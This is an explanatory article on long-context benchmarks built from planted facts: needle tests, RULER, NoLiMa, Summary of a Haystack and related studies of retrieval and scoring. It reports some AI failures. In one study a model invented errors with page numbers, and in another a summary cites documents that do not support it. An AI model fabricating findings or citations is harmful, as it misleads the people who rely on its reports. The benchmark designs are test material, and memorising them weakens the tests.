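# Synthetic long-context documents with planted facts as tests of language models

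## What planted-fact tests are and why they are built

A planted-fact test measures how well a language model finds and uses information in a large body of text. Test makers put facts into a set of documents, record where each one went, and ask the model questions that depend on them. Because they chose the facts, they can mark an answer right or wrong without rereading the documents. Researchers often call the planted fact a needle and the surrounding text a haystack, after an early test that hid one sentence among unrelated essays.

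### More text than anyone can check

Language models process text as tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so 100,000 tokens are about 75,000 words, the length of a novel. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at one time. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that windows have grown from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, then to a million and even ten million. It estimates that a person needs 60 hours to read 560,000 words. At that pace, reading 100,000 tokens takes about eight hours.

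Those eight hours cover only one reading, before anybody has written a question. To score a response, a tester also needs a gold reference, which consists of the correct answer and, where it matters, the documents that support it. An annotator looking for a single detail can stop at the right page, but one establishing a total, or confirming that something appears nowhere, has to read everything and miss nothing. Reference summaries are even harder to produce, and Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Summary of a Haystack*, call good ones at this length "prohibitively expensive".

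Some document collections are too large for any model's context window. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) simulates the archive of a technology company, with about 500,000 documents. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) puts that archive at 600.8 million tokens, sixty times the largest window in the survey. The usual method for such collections is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search step cuts the documents into passages, ranks them by similarity to the question, and passes the top few to the model, which answers from those alone.

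The search step also has weaknesses. A passage cut out of its document often loses the title, author and date, and ranking passages by similarity cannot determine in advance which combination a question needs. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* that the search returned at least one required passage far more reliably than it returned all of them. When a RAG system answers wrongly, either the search missed a passage or the model misread the passages it received. To tell which happened, a tester must know which documents contain the evidence.

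Public documents, or even the test's answers, may also be in a model's training data. Researchers call this contamination, and it lets a model answer from memory while ignoring the supplied text. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026) cites work in which a fairly small model, trained on reworded copies of leaked test questions, matched the much larger GPT-4. Invented facts avoid this problem. Balzac's cycle of novels *La Comédie humaine*, which runs to about two million tokens, is surely familiar to every large model. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) therefore plants new facts about fictional characters in it, which no model can have learned in training.

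### A toy example

Suppose a test maker invents a small delivery company with depots at Marl, Pell, Orrin and Denby. The maker also invents three facts about its repairs: the one at Marl cost €400, the one at Pell cost €250, and the one at Orrin cost €900. The maker spreads these facts over five short documents and keeps a table of where each one went.

| Document | Marl, €400 | Pell, €250 | Orrin, €900 |
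|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Email to the accounts office | yes | no | no |
| 2. Minutes of a managers' meeting | yes | yes | no |
| 3. Staff newsletter | no | no | no |
| 4. Letter from a heating contractor | no | no | yes |
| 5. Chat between two managers | no | yes | no |

This table is the truth record, the makers' list of the planted facts and where each occurs. The newsletter contains none of the three facts. It mentions that the Denby depot has a newly repaired roof but doesn't give the price, so it is a distractor, a text that resembles the evidence but does not answer the question.

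The maker can now read questions and gold references straight off the table.

| Question | Kind | Gold answer | Gold documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the repair at Orrin cost? | Single-fact | €900 | 4 |
| What do the repair costs in the documents add up to, counting each repair once? | Aggregation | €1,550 | 2 and 4 are enough; 1 and 5 repeat facts from 2 |
| What did the repair at Denby cost? | Absence | No document gives the cost | None |

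An aggregation question requires the model to count, sum or compare across passages. An absence question has no answer in the documents, and the correct response is to point that out. Wrong answers can show how a system failed. A system that answers €2,200 to the second question has added up every mention and so counted two repairs twice. One that answers €650 has missed the contractor's letter, perhaps because a search for "repair" ranked a letter about "heating work" too low. A system that gives any figure for Denby has invented it.

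### Three ways to get a checkable answer

The easiest way to build such a test is to insert the facts into text that already exists. For example, the maker could take five published essays and add one sentence about a depot to some of them. Banerjee and colleagues shuffle a pool of 66,834 one-sentence facts and join them up to the length they want. They then insert two further facts at random positions, record those positions, and ask a question that needs both. Because this method gives full control over length, they can also check the questions on short texts. At 10,000 characters, about 2,000 tokens, every leading model they tried gave the right answer with the right evidence at least 98% of the time, so a failure at a million characters cannot come from an unclear question.

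A drawback of insertion is that the planted fact may not fit the text around it. A sentence about a heating bill stands out in an essay on start-up companies, and Roig observes that this makes the needle easier to find. Such a cue is a shortcut that lets a model answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WildTrace*, list several shortcuts that insertion can leave behind, including the position of the fact, words it shares with the question, and a style that does not match its surroundings.

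A second approach starts from the facts and writes the documents around them, as in the toy example. Roig first fills a database with people, contracts and amounts, and a program then uses templates to turn the entries into leases and reports. The evidence therefore fits naturally into the documents. A database query can compute the answer to an aggregation question, however many documents the question spans. If a test may have leaked into training data, a new set of names and numbers produces another one.

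Templates produce monotonous text, so some makers have a language model write the documents instead. The prose is more natural, but the truth record becomes less reliable because the writing model may leave out the €900 or invent a price for Denby. Either mistake causes a correct answer to be marked wrong. Laban and colleagues, who generate their documents this way, ran more than five kinds of check to confirm that each fact appeared in the place listed in the record.

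Generated documents also raise a question of validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. Roig claims only that success on such documents is "necessary (not sufficient)" for success on real ones. It may not even be necessary, because generated documents can resemble one another more than real ones do, as Sun and colleagues found when they compared their archive with a real company's documents. A system might fail on hundreds of near-identical leases and still handle messier real files.

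The remaining option is to plant nothing and annotate the evidence already in natural documents, meaning texts written for their own purposes. For the depots, that would mean finding a real company's papers, reading them, and marking every passage that bears on a repair. Such papers already contain distractors, such as last year's bill or a manager's faulty memory of the price, and there is no planted sentence for a model to detect by its style. But the work is again laborious (Chen and colleagues kept 481 of 3,506 candidate questions), and contamination is again a risk. Length is also hard to vary. Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, note that tasks built on natural text are difficult to extend once they exist, while a maker of synthetic tests can always add filler.

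### Why length alone does not make a test hard

Adding filler does not necessarily make a test harder. Goldman and colleagues object to grouping tasks by the number of input tokens and propose two other measures, dispersion and scope. Dispersion is how hard the necessary information is to find. It rises when the wording obscures the information, when more irrelevant material separates its parts, or when the text repeats it in fewer places. Scope is the minimum amount of information needed to answer.

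Their example is the Wikipedia article on New York City. A question about the city's population has small scope and low dispersion. Counting the syllables in the article requires the whole text, but every syllable is easy to find, so the scope is large and the dispersion low. Working out whether the mayor was elected before or after Hurricane Sandy requires passages from at least two places, which raises the dispersion. A question about what makes the city prominent internationally has large scope and high dispersion.

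The depot questions can be sorted in the same way. The cost at Marl appears in two documents and the cost at Orrin in one, so the Orrin cost is more dispersed. The total has a scope of three facts. The Denby question fits less well because there is no evidence to find, yet a careful reader has to go through all five documents to be sure. Goldman and colleagues deliberately keep their terms informal, and admit that they used a good deal of subjective judgement to place existing tests on the two scales.

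Length alone may still reduce accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put filler between the information in a short problem and the question about it, and checked separately that the models could recite the problem word for word. Accuracy on mathematics, exam questions and programming still fell by between 13.9% and 85%. Even blank space lowered accuracy. With up to 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 percentage points on any of four tasks, while Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 on one of them.

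A reply came from Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, who hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and asked for the code. With neutral filler, a small open model called Qwen2.5-1.5B kept an accuracy of at least 0.96 up to 32,000 tokens. With filler made of other code sentences, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy dropped to between 0.11 and 0.21. That drop is less telling than it looks, because nothing in the text marks one of the river's codes as the right one. A truth record settles an answer only if nothing else in the haystack contradicts it. The result with neutral filler is the sounder half of the reply, and a much larger model bears it out on a reasoning task. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* reports that *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026)

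 does not owe its main finding to length: when the input to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 grew from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens of unsolved practice puzzles, its score slipped from 44.2% to 42.0%, a difference within the range of chance.

The clearest evidence for dispersion comes from *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026). Models received a list of random letter strings, about 128,000 tokens long, and had to find the only five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 97% of the time. Adding eight decoys, each a sorted run with one pair swapped, cut that to 1% when they were scattered through the list, but the score was 98% when the same kind of decoys were grouped with the target. Shortening the strings had a similar effect. It raised the number of words from 26,000 to 60,000 at the same token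 count, and GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%. Many failures occurred because models ran out of output tokens, so the scores partly reflect how much reasoning each search required. That extra reasoning is still an effect of dispersion, and the input length stayed the same throughout.

Test makers have since tried to improve on both measures, and on realism. Needle tests hide a single sentence in unrelated text. Summary of a Haystack repeats facts across a hundred documents and requires sources as well as answers. Roig's RIKER derives its documents from a database, and EnterpriseRAG-Bench simulates a company's archive. *Oolong* (2025) requires counting over assembled text and real transcripts, while WildTrace uses evidence already present in real documents. HELMET and LongBioBench provide evidence on whether synthetic scores predict results on other tasks.

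## Needle tests: one sentence hidden in unrelated text

### Kamradt's test

Greg Kamradt released the original Needle in a Haystack test in 2023. Its haystack is a selection of essays by Paul Graham, an investor who writes mostly about start-up companies. The needle is a sentence that names eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day as the best thing to do in San Francisco. Arize's *The Needle In a Haystack Test*, a post on a software company's blog, describes the procedure:

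1. Cut the essays to a chosen length, from 1,000 tokens up to the limit of the model's context window.
2. Insert the needle at a chosen depth, where 0% is the top of the text and 100% the bottom.
3. Give the model the text, ask for the best thing to do in San Francisco, and tell it to rely on the text alone.
4. Check the answer against the needle.
5. Repeat with other lengths and depths.

The scores fill a grid with text length on one axis and needle depth on the other, which shows where a model starts to miss the needle. *LLM Context Length Testing*, a chart of results for OpenAI's GPT-4, covers 15 lengths and 15 depths. In long texts, GPT-4 began to fail when the needle lay between 10% and 50% of the way down. Only the longer texts were tested a second time, so a single bad answer could determine a score for a shorter text.

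Leading models now pass tests of this kind almost without error if the text fits in their context window. The test by Banerjee and colleagues is slightly harder than Kamradt's because each question requires two planted facts, but OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of the questions correctly at every length up to a million characters, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Researchers still ran Kamradt's test in 2026, usually alongside harder ones, but it no longer distinguishes leading models from one another.

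### RULER and BABILong

Two test suites from 2024 kept the planted facts and made the questions harder. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists the thirteen tasks in one of them, RULER. Eight are variants of needle retrieval. In one other task, the model must follow a value as it passes from variable to variable. In two, it must find the words that occur most often, and in the last two it must answer questions that need several passages. The padding is again Graham's essays, or stock sentences such as "The sky is blue", repeated.

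RULER also popularised the idea of effective length, the longest text at which a model still scores above a fixed threshold. It set the threshold at 85.6%, the score of an older model, Llama 2, on texts of 4,000 tokens. A model with a window of 128,000 tokens may have an effective length of 32,000.

BABILong takes its facts from bAbI, an older set of reasoning exercises built from short, simple statements, and scatters them through the text of books. A model has to find the relevant statements and then chain them together, count them, handle a negation or keep track of a set. This is closer to the aggregation questions in the depot example than to a search for one sentence. However, some of the exercises are hard at any length. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) point out in *NOLIMA* that accuracy on the counting task is only 28% with no padding, so a low score on a long version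 of that task is little evidence that length caused the errors.

### Questions that repeat the needle

The question shares words with the needle in both suites, and shares even more in Kamradt's test. *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) gives Kamradt's question as "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?" Nine of its ten words also occur in the needle. A model can find the passage that most resembles the question and copy the rest of the sentence. Attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate each token to the others, is very good at finding such repetitions.

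Modarressi and colleagues measured this overlap as the share of the question's words that also appear in the relevant text. It was 0.905 for Kamradt's test, 0.571 for RULER's single-needle tasks and 0.553 for BABILong. They then built a test, NoLiMa, in which the overlap is 0.069. One of its needles is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" The two sentences share only the word "to", so a model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden to connect them. A harder version asks who has been to the state of Saxony, so the model also has to know that Dresden is in Saxony. Modarressi and colleagues call these one-hop and two-hop questions.

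Removing the overlap creates a new problem, because the haystack may contain another character who has been to Dresden. Modarressi and colleagues used snippets from ten books and cleaned them in two stages. First, a program listed the words closest in spelling or meaning to each question's keywords, and a researcher chose which of those words should have their sentences removed. Then they gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the books in pieces of about 250 tokens and asked it every question about each piece. Whenever it found a possible answer, a researcher decided whether to delete the passage. They repeated this until no more passages needed deleting.

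The finished test has 58 pairs of needle and question. With five haystacks and 26 positions for the needle, that makes 7,540 trials at each length. Modarressi and colleagues also compute a base score for every model, to show whether it can answer the questions at all. For each pair, they take the model's best result among texts of 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens, then average over the pairs. They define effective length as the longest text at which the model keeps at least 85% of its base score. GPT-4o has a base score of 99.3, so its threshold is 84.4. It scored 89.2 at 8,000 tokens and 81.6 at 16,000, so its effective length is 8,000.

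They tested twelve models, all with advertised windows of at least 128,000 tokens. Five of them show the range of results:

| Model | Advertised window | Base score | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128,000 | 99.3 | 89.2 | 69.7 | 8,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 128,000 | 97.3 | 72.1 | 42.7 | 2,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million | 92.6 | 63.9 | 48.2 | 2,000 |
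| Command R+ | 128,000 | 90.9 | 39.5 | 7.4 | under 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200,000 | 87.6 | 61.7 | 29.8 | 4,000 |

At 32,000 tokens, ten of the twelve models had lost more than half of their base score. The method slightly exaggerates the drop for weaker models, because the base score is the best of three attempts. GPT-4o mini has a base score of 84.9 but scored only 67.7 at 1,000 tokens, one of the lengths used to set the base. The effect is small for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and length clearly caused their decline.

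The best evidence that shared words explain the high scores elsewhere comes from an experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. At 32,000 tokens, it correctly answered 56.2% of one-hop and 25.9% of two-hop questions. When the question named the opera house directly, as in Kamradt's test, accuracy rose to 98.5%. Modarressi and colleagues also tried keeping the original questions but offering four names to choose from, one of them correct. Accuracy rose to 93.1% on one-hop and 87.2% on two-hop questions. Guessing among four names would be right only a quarter of the time, so most of the gain must come from having a name to look for.

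Words shared between the question and the text can also mislead a model. When Modarressi and colleagues added a sentence that contained the question's keyword, "Dresden", but had nothing to do with Yuki, GPT-4o's effective length fell from 8,000 tokens to 1,000.

Models that reason at length before they answer did better, but they still did poorly on long texts. On the ten hardest pairs, OpenAI's o1 fell from a base score of 99.9 to 31.1 at 32,000 tokens. Writing out the steps is of limited use because the hard part is recognising the needle, and the question gives only one clue, which can't be broken into parts.

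All of these models are now old. In 2026 Banerjee and colleagues reran a few NoLiMa needles on newer ones, with texts of up to a million characters. In one needle, a character named Stuart has been a vegan for years, and the two-hop question is who cannot eat brandade, a fish dish. At every length, GPT-5 correctly answered all the one-hop questions and at least 14 of the 16 two-hop questions. As the text grew from 10,000 characters to a million, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, fell from 16 correct one-hop answers to 8, and from 10 correct two-hop answers to 4.

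Each length has only 16 cases, so one answer changes the score by more than six percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash got 9 two-hop questions right at 20,000 characters and 13 at a million, a difference that cannot be an effect of length. The rerun also covers only needles about diet, not those about places such as the opera house. Still, GPT-5's near-perfect record on texts many times longer than 32,000 tokens is a real change from 2025, though it applies only to the best models.

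Search engines also depend on resemblance. Banerjee and colleagues ranked every line of the haystack by its similarity to the question and counted how much of the top-ranked text they needed to include the evidence. For two-hop questions in a million characters of text, they needed more than 202,000 characters, about a fifth of the haystack. A RAG system that passes on only the top few passages would have missed the needle nearly every time.

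### Needles that look out of place

Even without shared words, a needle can stand out because it fits poorly with the surrounding text. *Logic Haystacks* (Sileo, 2026) removed this contrast by generating the needle and the haystack from the same grammar. The text consists of up to 2,048 short statements, about 25,000 tokens, and the model has to name the ones that together contradict a given claim. In an example from the 2025 preprint, the text includes "Everyone who is happy is rich" and "Mary is happy", and the claim is that Mary is not rich. A third statement, that Nina is rich, is a distractor.

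Writing thousands of such statements without accidental contradictions is difficult. Sileo paired every sentence with a logical formula and checked the formulas with a theorem prover, a program that can prove whether a set of formulas is consistent. The process starts with groups of 32 statements and repeatedly merges them in pairs. If a merged group contains a contradiction, the program deletes one of the statements responsible and checks again.

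Sileo also used the prover to verify the answers, removing each statement in the evidence in turn and checking whether the contradiction remained. If it did, the statement was unnecessary and Sileo discarded the example. Every remaining question therefore has exactly one correct answer, backed by a proof. Few test makers can guarantee this, and the computation took 12 days.

Sileo ran the same questions with two kinds of padding, the generated statements and sentences from Graham's essays. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and several sizes of Llama, all of which scored almost perfectly on ordinary needle tests at 32,000 tokens. With generated padding, accuracy was already falling at 128 statements. When the contradiction involved two statements, no model scored above 20% at 1,024 statements. Scores were much higher with essay padding.

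That gap has more than one cause. The generated statements match the needle in style, but they also repeat the same names and adjectives, so the text may contain dozens of other facts about Mary or about being rich. Essays used as padding don't contain these similar facts. The experiment shows that unrelated padding makes a test too easy, but not how much of this is due to style. The models were also small or old by 2026, and lists of such sentences don't resemble documents people would normally read.

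In *Haystack Engineering*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) used realistic text instead. Their benchmark, HaystackCraft, places the articles that answer a question among other Wikipedia articles that a search engine would confuse with them. The 500 questions come from two existing collections, and some need facts from as many as four articles. For each question, the researchers included the articles that contain the answer, ranked the rest of the English Wikipedia (almost seven million articles) by relevance to the question, and added the highest-ranked ones until the text reached the intended length. None of the text is invented, and each needle is a whole article.

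Li and colleagues tested twelve models on this task, and all of them got worse as the text grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. For eleven of the twelve, distractor articles found by similarity of meaning to the question did more harm at the longer lengths than those found by shared words. Li and colleagues then reranked the articles by the links between them, much as web search engines do. This moved articles that only sounded relevant down the ranking and raised scores by as much as 44%.

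Li and colleagues also let models do several rounds of research. One question asks which continent the country that includes Luahoko is in. A model should first find that Luahoko belongs to Tonga, then search for Tonga. If it gets the first step wrong, its next search will turn up the wrong articles. When they forced eight models to complete two or three rounds, scores generally fell, even for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 mini had kept up with GPT-5 in a single round but did far worse over several, a difference that a test with one fixed haystack would have missed.

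Using real articles introduces contamination, since every model has been trained on Wikipedia. Li and colleagues argue that the models must have been using the supplied text, because all of their scores fell as it got longer. This follows only partly, because distractors can confuse a model that partly remembers the answer, and a decline does not show how many of the correct answers came from memory. Their focus on questions that combine several articles is a better safeguard, because they found those questions less open to memorisation.

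In *When Auditors Fabricate*, a student project from September 2026, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues tested whether absurd insertions are easier to find than plausible ones. They planted three errors in each of 150 published papers: a misspelling, a reversed claim (for example, "improvements" changed to "deteriorations"), and an absurd phrase, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". They asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors. In the runs with one to seven papers at a time, it found 9 of 12 absurd insertions, 6 of 12 reversals and 6 of 12 misspellings.

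The result points in the expected direction, but it is very weak evidence. The difference is three items, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time if absurd and plausible errors were equally easy to find. The items were also not independent, because 8 of the 12 absurd insertions were the same phrase, "dolphin choir". The test used one model and one run. The model also had to fetch the papers from web addresses, so it may never have seen some of the errors it missed.

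In the same study, given eight papers at a time, the model found only 4 of 144 errors and made up others, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", with page numbers. It is unclear whether the model failed to read the papers or failed to download them. In either case, it had picked up what kind of needle to expect and invented examples. Checking its list against a truth record exposes the inventions at once, whereas a person with only the list would have to search the papers for them.

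### Where the facts lie

Kamradt's grid moves one needle up and down the text. The Balzac study, *Not All Needles Are Found*, also varied how several facts were spread. Its first experiment followed Kamradt's pattern, with ten lengths and ten depths, but the needle was a paragraph of invented facts about the characters. Some questions asked for a stated fact, some for an inference, and some for information that the text did not contain. Another language model (an "LLM judge") graded the answers. A person checked 60 of its grades and agreed with 59.

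Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 found nearly all of the stated facts regardless of position, in Gemini's case up to a million tokens. GPT-5 mini dropped to about 80% when the paragraph was exactly halfway through the text. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most trouble with the middle, where it got only about half of the inferences right. Other researchers have often seen this dip, which is known as "lost in the middle", and Laban and colleagues look for a similar effect in summaries. The researchers made shorter haystacks by having a program summarise the novels rather than cut them, so short texts differ from long ones in style and density as well as size, which makes results at different lengths harder to compare.

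The second experiment kept each model's window full and scattered ten separate facts according to nine statistical distributions. Some spread the facts evenly, some pushed them towards the two ends, and others bunched them in the middle. These are the shares of stated facts that each model found in four of the nine arrangements:

| Arrangement of the ten facts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
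|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even (uniform) | 90% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Mostly at the two ends (arcsine) | 80% | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Bunched in the middle (normal) | 80% | 60% | 0% | 90% |
| Tightly bunched in the middle (Lorentzian) | 80% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

*Not All Needles Are Found* calls the failures "Distributional Collapse" and attributes them to overly dispersed evidence. GPT-5 mini's results contradict this, because it found every fact when the facts were spread evenly, the most dispersed arrangement possible, and none when they were packed together in the middle. Claude Haiku 4.5 fits the description better, since it did poorly even with the facts at the two ends, but its scores follow no clear order.

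The evidence here is also weaker than the statistics suggest. The study compares GPT-5 mini's ten out of ten with its zero out of ten and puts the odds that chance produced the difference at about one in 100,000. That calculation treats the ten questions as separate trials, but the model answered a whole quiz in one response, and each arrangement had one quiz per prompt. In the quiz where it found nothing, GPT-5 mini also drew no inferences and scored 100% on the questions about missing information. A single response that declared every answer absent would produce this pattern. To rule that out, the researchers would need to repeat the quiz with new facts and new positions.

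The evidence for the effect of the instructions is much stronger, because the first experiment tested them over the whole grid. Half of the quizzes ended with a warning not to make anything up. With a full context window, the warning raised GPT-5 mini's score on questions about missing information from 73% to 90%, but lowered the share of stated facts the model found from 89% to 72%. The model became more likely to say that something was missing, whether or not it was. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results hardly changed. A test therefore needs both questions about missing information and questions that the text answers, since a model that always says "not mentioned" would score perfectly on the first kind alone.

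### When the model can search

In all of these tests the model receives the text in one piece. Belcak and colleagues instead stored the text in files and gave the model a command line. The model could search a file for a word or open a window of up to 8,000 characters, one command at a time. When the conversation reached a set length, usually 12,000 tokens, the model summarized its progress and started again from the summary. The table shows accuracy for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the whole input in the prompt and with selective reading from files.

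| Benchmark | Type of text | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle in a Haystack | planted | 60.0 → 100.0 (+40.0) | 80.0 → 100.0 (+20.0) |
| RULER | planted | 62.5 → 95.7 (+33.2) | 65.5 → 96.4 (+30.9) |
| BABILong | planted | 67.1 → 92.0 (+24.9) | 70.7 → 94.0 (+23.3) |
| Counting-Stars, all numbers correct | planted | 65.1 → 81.2 (+16.1) | 76.6 → 81.2 (+4.6) |
| AA-LCR | natural | 65.0 → 84.0 (+19.0) | 82.0 → 83.0 (+1.0) |
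| LOONG | natural | 70.1 → 79.3 (+9.2) | 79.3 → 82.7 (+3.4) |
| LongBench v2 | mostly natural | 68.0 → 67.6 (−0.4) | 70.8 → 72.6 (+1.8) |

Counting-Stars scatters 32 numbers through a text and tests whether a model can list all of them. AA-LCR and LOONG use sets of real reports, papers and legal documents, and LongBench v2 also includes long dialogues and code.

Selective reading appears to help a great deal with planted facts and only modestly with natural documents, but missing text may explain some of the difference. The largest gains are on the tests with the longest inputs, up to 500,000 tokens for Needle in a Haystack and RULER and a million for BABILong. Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens. Belcak and colleagues do not explain what happened to text that did not fit, and their token counts suggest that much of it never reached Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, in which case neither model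 could have found a needle there. BABILong's questions use five lengths between 64,000 and a million tokens. If each length had an equal share of the questions, the average input would be more than 250,000 tokens, but the counts work out at about 131,000 per question for Opus 4.5 and 126,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The LongBench v2 comparison is doubtful for a different reason. Without summaries, Opus 4.5 took in only about 35,000 new tokens per question but reread more than 500,000 from earlier turns. It seems to have been reading selectively already, which would explain why the scores barely differ.

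Two benchmarks allow a cleaner comparison because their inputs fit comfortably into both models' context windows. On Counting-Stars, which uses planted facts, selective reading raised Opus 4.5's score by 16.1 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 4.6. On AA-LCR, which uses real documents, the gains were 19.0 and 1.0 points. The gains differed much more between the two models than between planted and natural text, and the model that was worse at reading everything at once gained more on both benchmarks.

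Tools also change what a needle score measures. With tools, GPT-5.6 Sol used about 1,600 input tokens per question on Kamradt's test, compared with 108,000 when it read the text directly. A search for "San Francisco" finds the needle in a text of any length, so the score depends on whether the model searches for a word that occurs in the needle, rather than on how well it reads long inputs. The question supplies such a word, and Belcak and colleagues attribute the perfect scores to this overlap between question and needle. Some of RULER's tasks change even more, because a short command can count the words in a file exactly.

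A NoLiMa needle would better test a model with search tools, but Belcak and colleagues did not include any. A search for "Dresden" would find nothing, because the needle does not contain the question's keyword and Modarressi and colleagues had removed similar words from the haystack. The model would have to think of landmarks in the city and search for each one, or read the whole file in small pieces. Real documents often pose the same difficulty as the contractor's letter in the depot example.

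## Summary of a Haystack: facts repeated across a hundred documents

A needle test usually has one right passage for each question, and a model that finds it can stop reading. Laban and colleagues at Salesforce designed the benchmark Summary of a Haystack (SummHay) so that stopping early lowers the score. It repeats each fact in several documents of a large collection. A system has to summarise what the collection contains on one subject and cite every document that supports each point.

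### Writing the documents

The researchers build each haystack from the top down, with language models doing most of the writing:

1. Choose a topic, such as three students talking about how to prepare for an exam.
2. Have a model propose subtopics, such as study techniques or managing stress. No two may overlap, and each must have room for at least three separate facts.
3. Have the model write specific facts for each subtopic, which the researchers call insights. An insight should mention a number, a date or a name, and should fit only one subtopic. One insight about managing stress is that a student uses the meditation app Calm for 15 minutes each morning.
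4. Draw a random set of insights from several subtopics and tell a model to write a document of about 750 words that includes all of them. Repeat until there are 100 documents.
5. Have a model turn each subtopic into a question, such as "What do the students discuss regarding stress management?"

The random draws in step 4 supply the truth record. There are ten haystacks, five made of conversations and five of news articles. On average a haystack has 93,000 tokens, 9.2 subtopics and 62 insights, and every insight appears in at least five documents. Each subtopic is one task, for a total of 92.

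Each of the 62 insights appears in at least five documents, which makes at least 310 placements, or an average of about three per document. A single conversation may therefore be evidence for three questions and a distractor for the other six. Unlike the essays in Kamradt's test, no part of the haystack is neutral padding.

Repeating an insight across documents makes it easier to report but harder to cite. A system can report the insight after finding only one of the documents that contain it, so its dispersion is low, in the terms of Goldman and colleagues. To cite it properly, the system has to find them all, which widens the scope. The citations also offer some protection against contamination. The news haystacks were based on real articles, so a model may have learned some of their facts in training, but it cannot have learned which documents in the haystack contain each fact.

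### Checking the record

The scores are valid only if each insight appears in every document recorded as containing it and in no others. Laban and colleagues checked this differently for the two kinds of text.

For news, GPT-4o first removed overlapping subtopics and duplicate insights. It then re-sorted the remaining insights into subtopics, and the researchers dropped any insight that it did not put back in its original subtopic. GPT-4o also wrote the articles and ran two kinds of checks on each. In one, it looked for insights that did not belong in the article and, if it found any, rewrote the article without those sentences. In the other, it looked for assigned insights that were missing and added them. Each check ran for up to five rounds. When the researchers read the cases that still failed, they found mostly paraphrases and missing details.

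For conversations, the researchers compared the subtopics by eye. They also showed the model all the existing insights whenever they asked for new ones. GPT-3.5 then wrote each conversation in chapters, with one insight per chapter, and GPT-4o checked whether each chapter contained the intended insight. If it did not, GPT-3.5 tried again, up to ten times. Fewer than 1% of chapters needed five or more attempts.

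This second procedure confirms that an insight is present, but the paper doesn't describe a search for stray insights in the conversations. A chapter about breathing exercises might mention the Calm app in passing, and a system that correctly cited that chapter for the app would lose marks. The news procedure checks for both missing and stray insights, though it relies on GPT-4o to check text it generated itself.

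Laban and colleagues inspected some of the material by hand but give no error rate. They also point to how well people did on the finished task as evidence of quality. That evidence is mixed, because about a fifth of the documents that people cited for an insight did not contain it, according to the record. Some of these mismatches were presumably human mistakes and others may have come from gaps in the record, but the paper does not separate the two.

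### Coverage, citation and joint scores

A system must answer in bullet points, each followed by document numbers in brackets. For each insight in the record, the marker looks for a bullet that covers it. Full coverage scores 100, partial coverage 50 and no coverage 0. The coverage score is the average over all the subtopic's insights.

For every insight that is at least partly covered, a program compares the documents cited in the matching bullet with those in the record. Precision is the share of the cited documents that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct documents that the bullet cites. The program combines the two into an F1 score, which is high only if both are high:

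F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The citation score is the average F1 over the covered insights. Laban and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a summary about exam stress and three insights:

| Insight | Documents in the record | Documents cited | Coverage | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute break after every 25 minutes of study (the Pomodoro technique) | 8, 32, 79, 83, 95 | 79, 80 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 29 |
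| Calm app for 15 minutes each morning | 11, 30, 46, 53, 79, 80 | 11, 46, 53, 54, 79 | 50 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Ten minutes of deep breathing before bed | 8, 32, 46, 53, 69, 91, 95 | no matching bullet | 0 | – | – | – |

The second insight gets half marks because the summary mentions the app but leaves out the 15 minutes each morning. The coverage score is (100 + 50 + 0) / 3 = 50, and the citation score is (29 + 73) / 2 = 51.

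The joint score multiplies coverage by F1 for each insight before averaging, and an insight that the summary misses counts as zero:

(100 × 0.29 + 50 × 0.73 + 0) / 3 = 21.8

Multiplying the two averages would give 25.5. The joint score is lower because the fully covered insight has the worse citations. A system therefore can't make up for a badly cited insight by citing a vaguer one well.

Another summary, by GPT-3.5, cited the same three documents (54, 80 and 46) after every bullet, including one about the Pomodoro technique, which none of them mentions. The citation score can catch such errors, and the summary's joint score was 6 even though it reads smoothly and looks well sourced.

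### Marking by people and by language models

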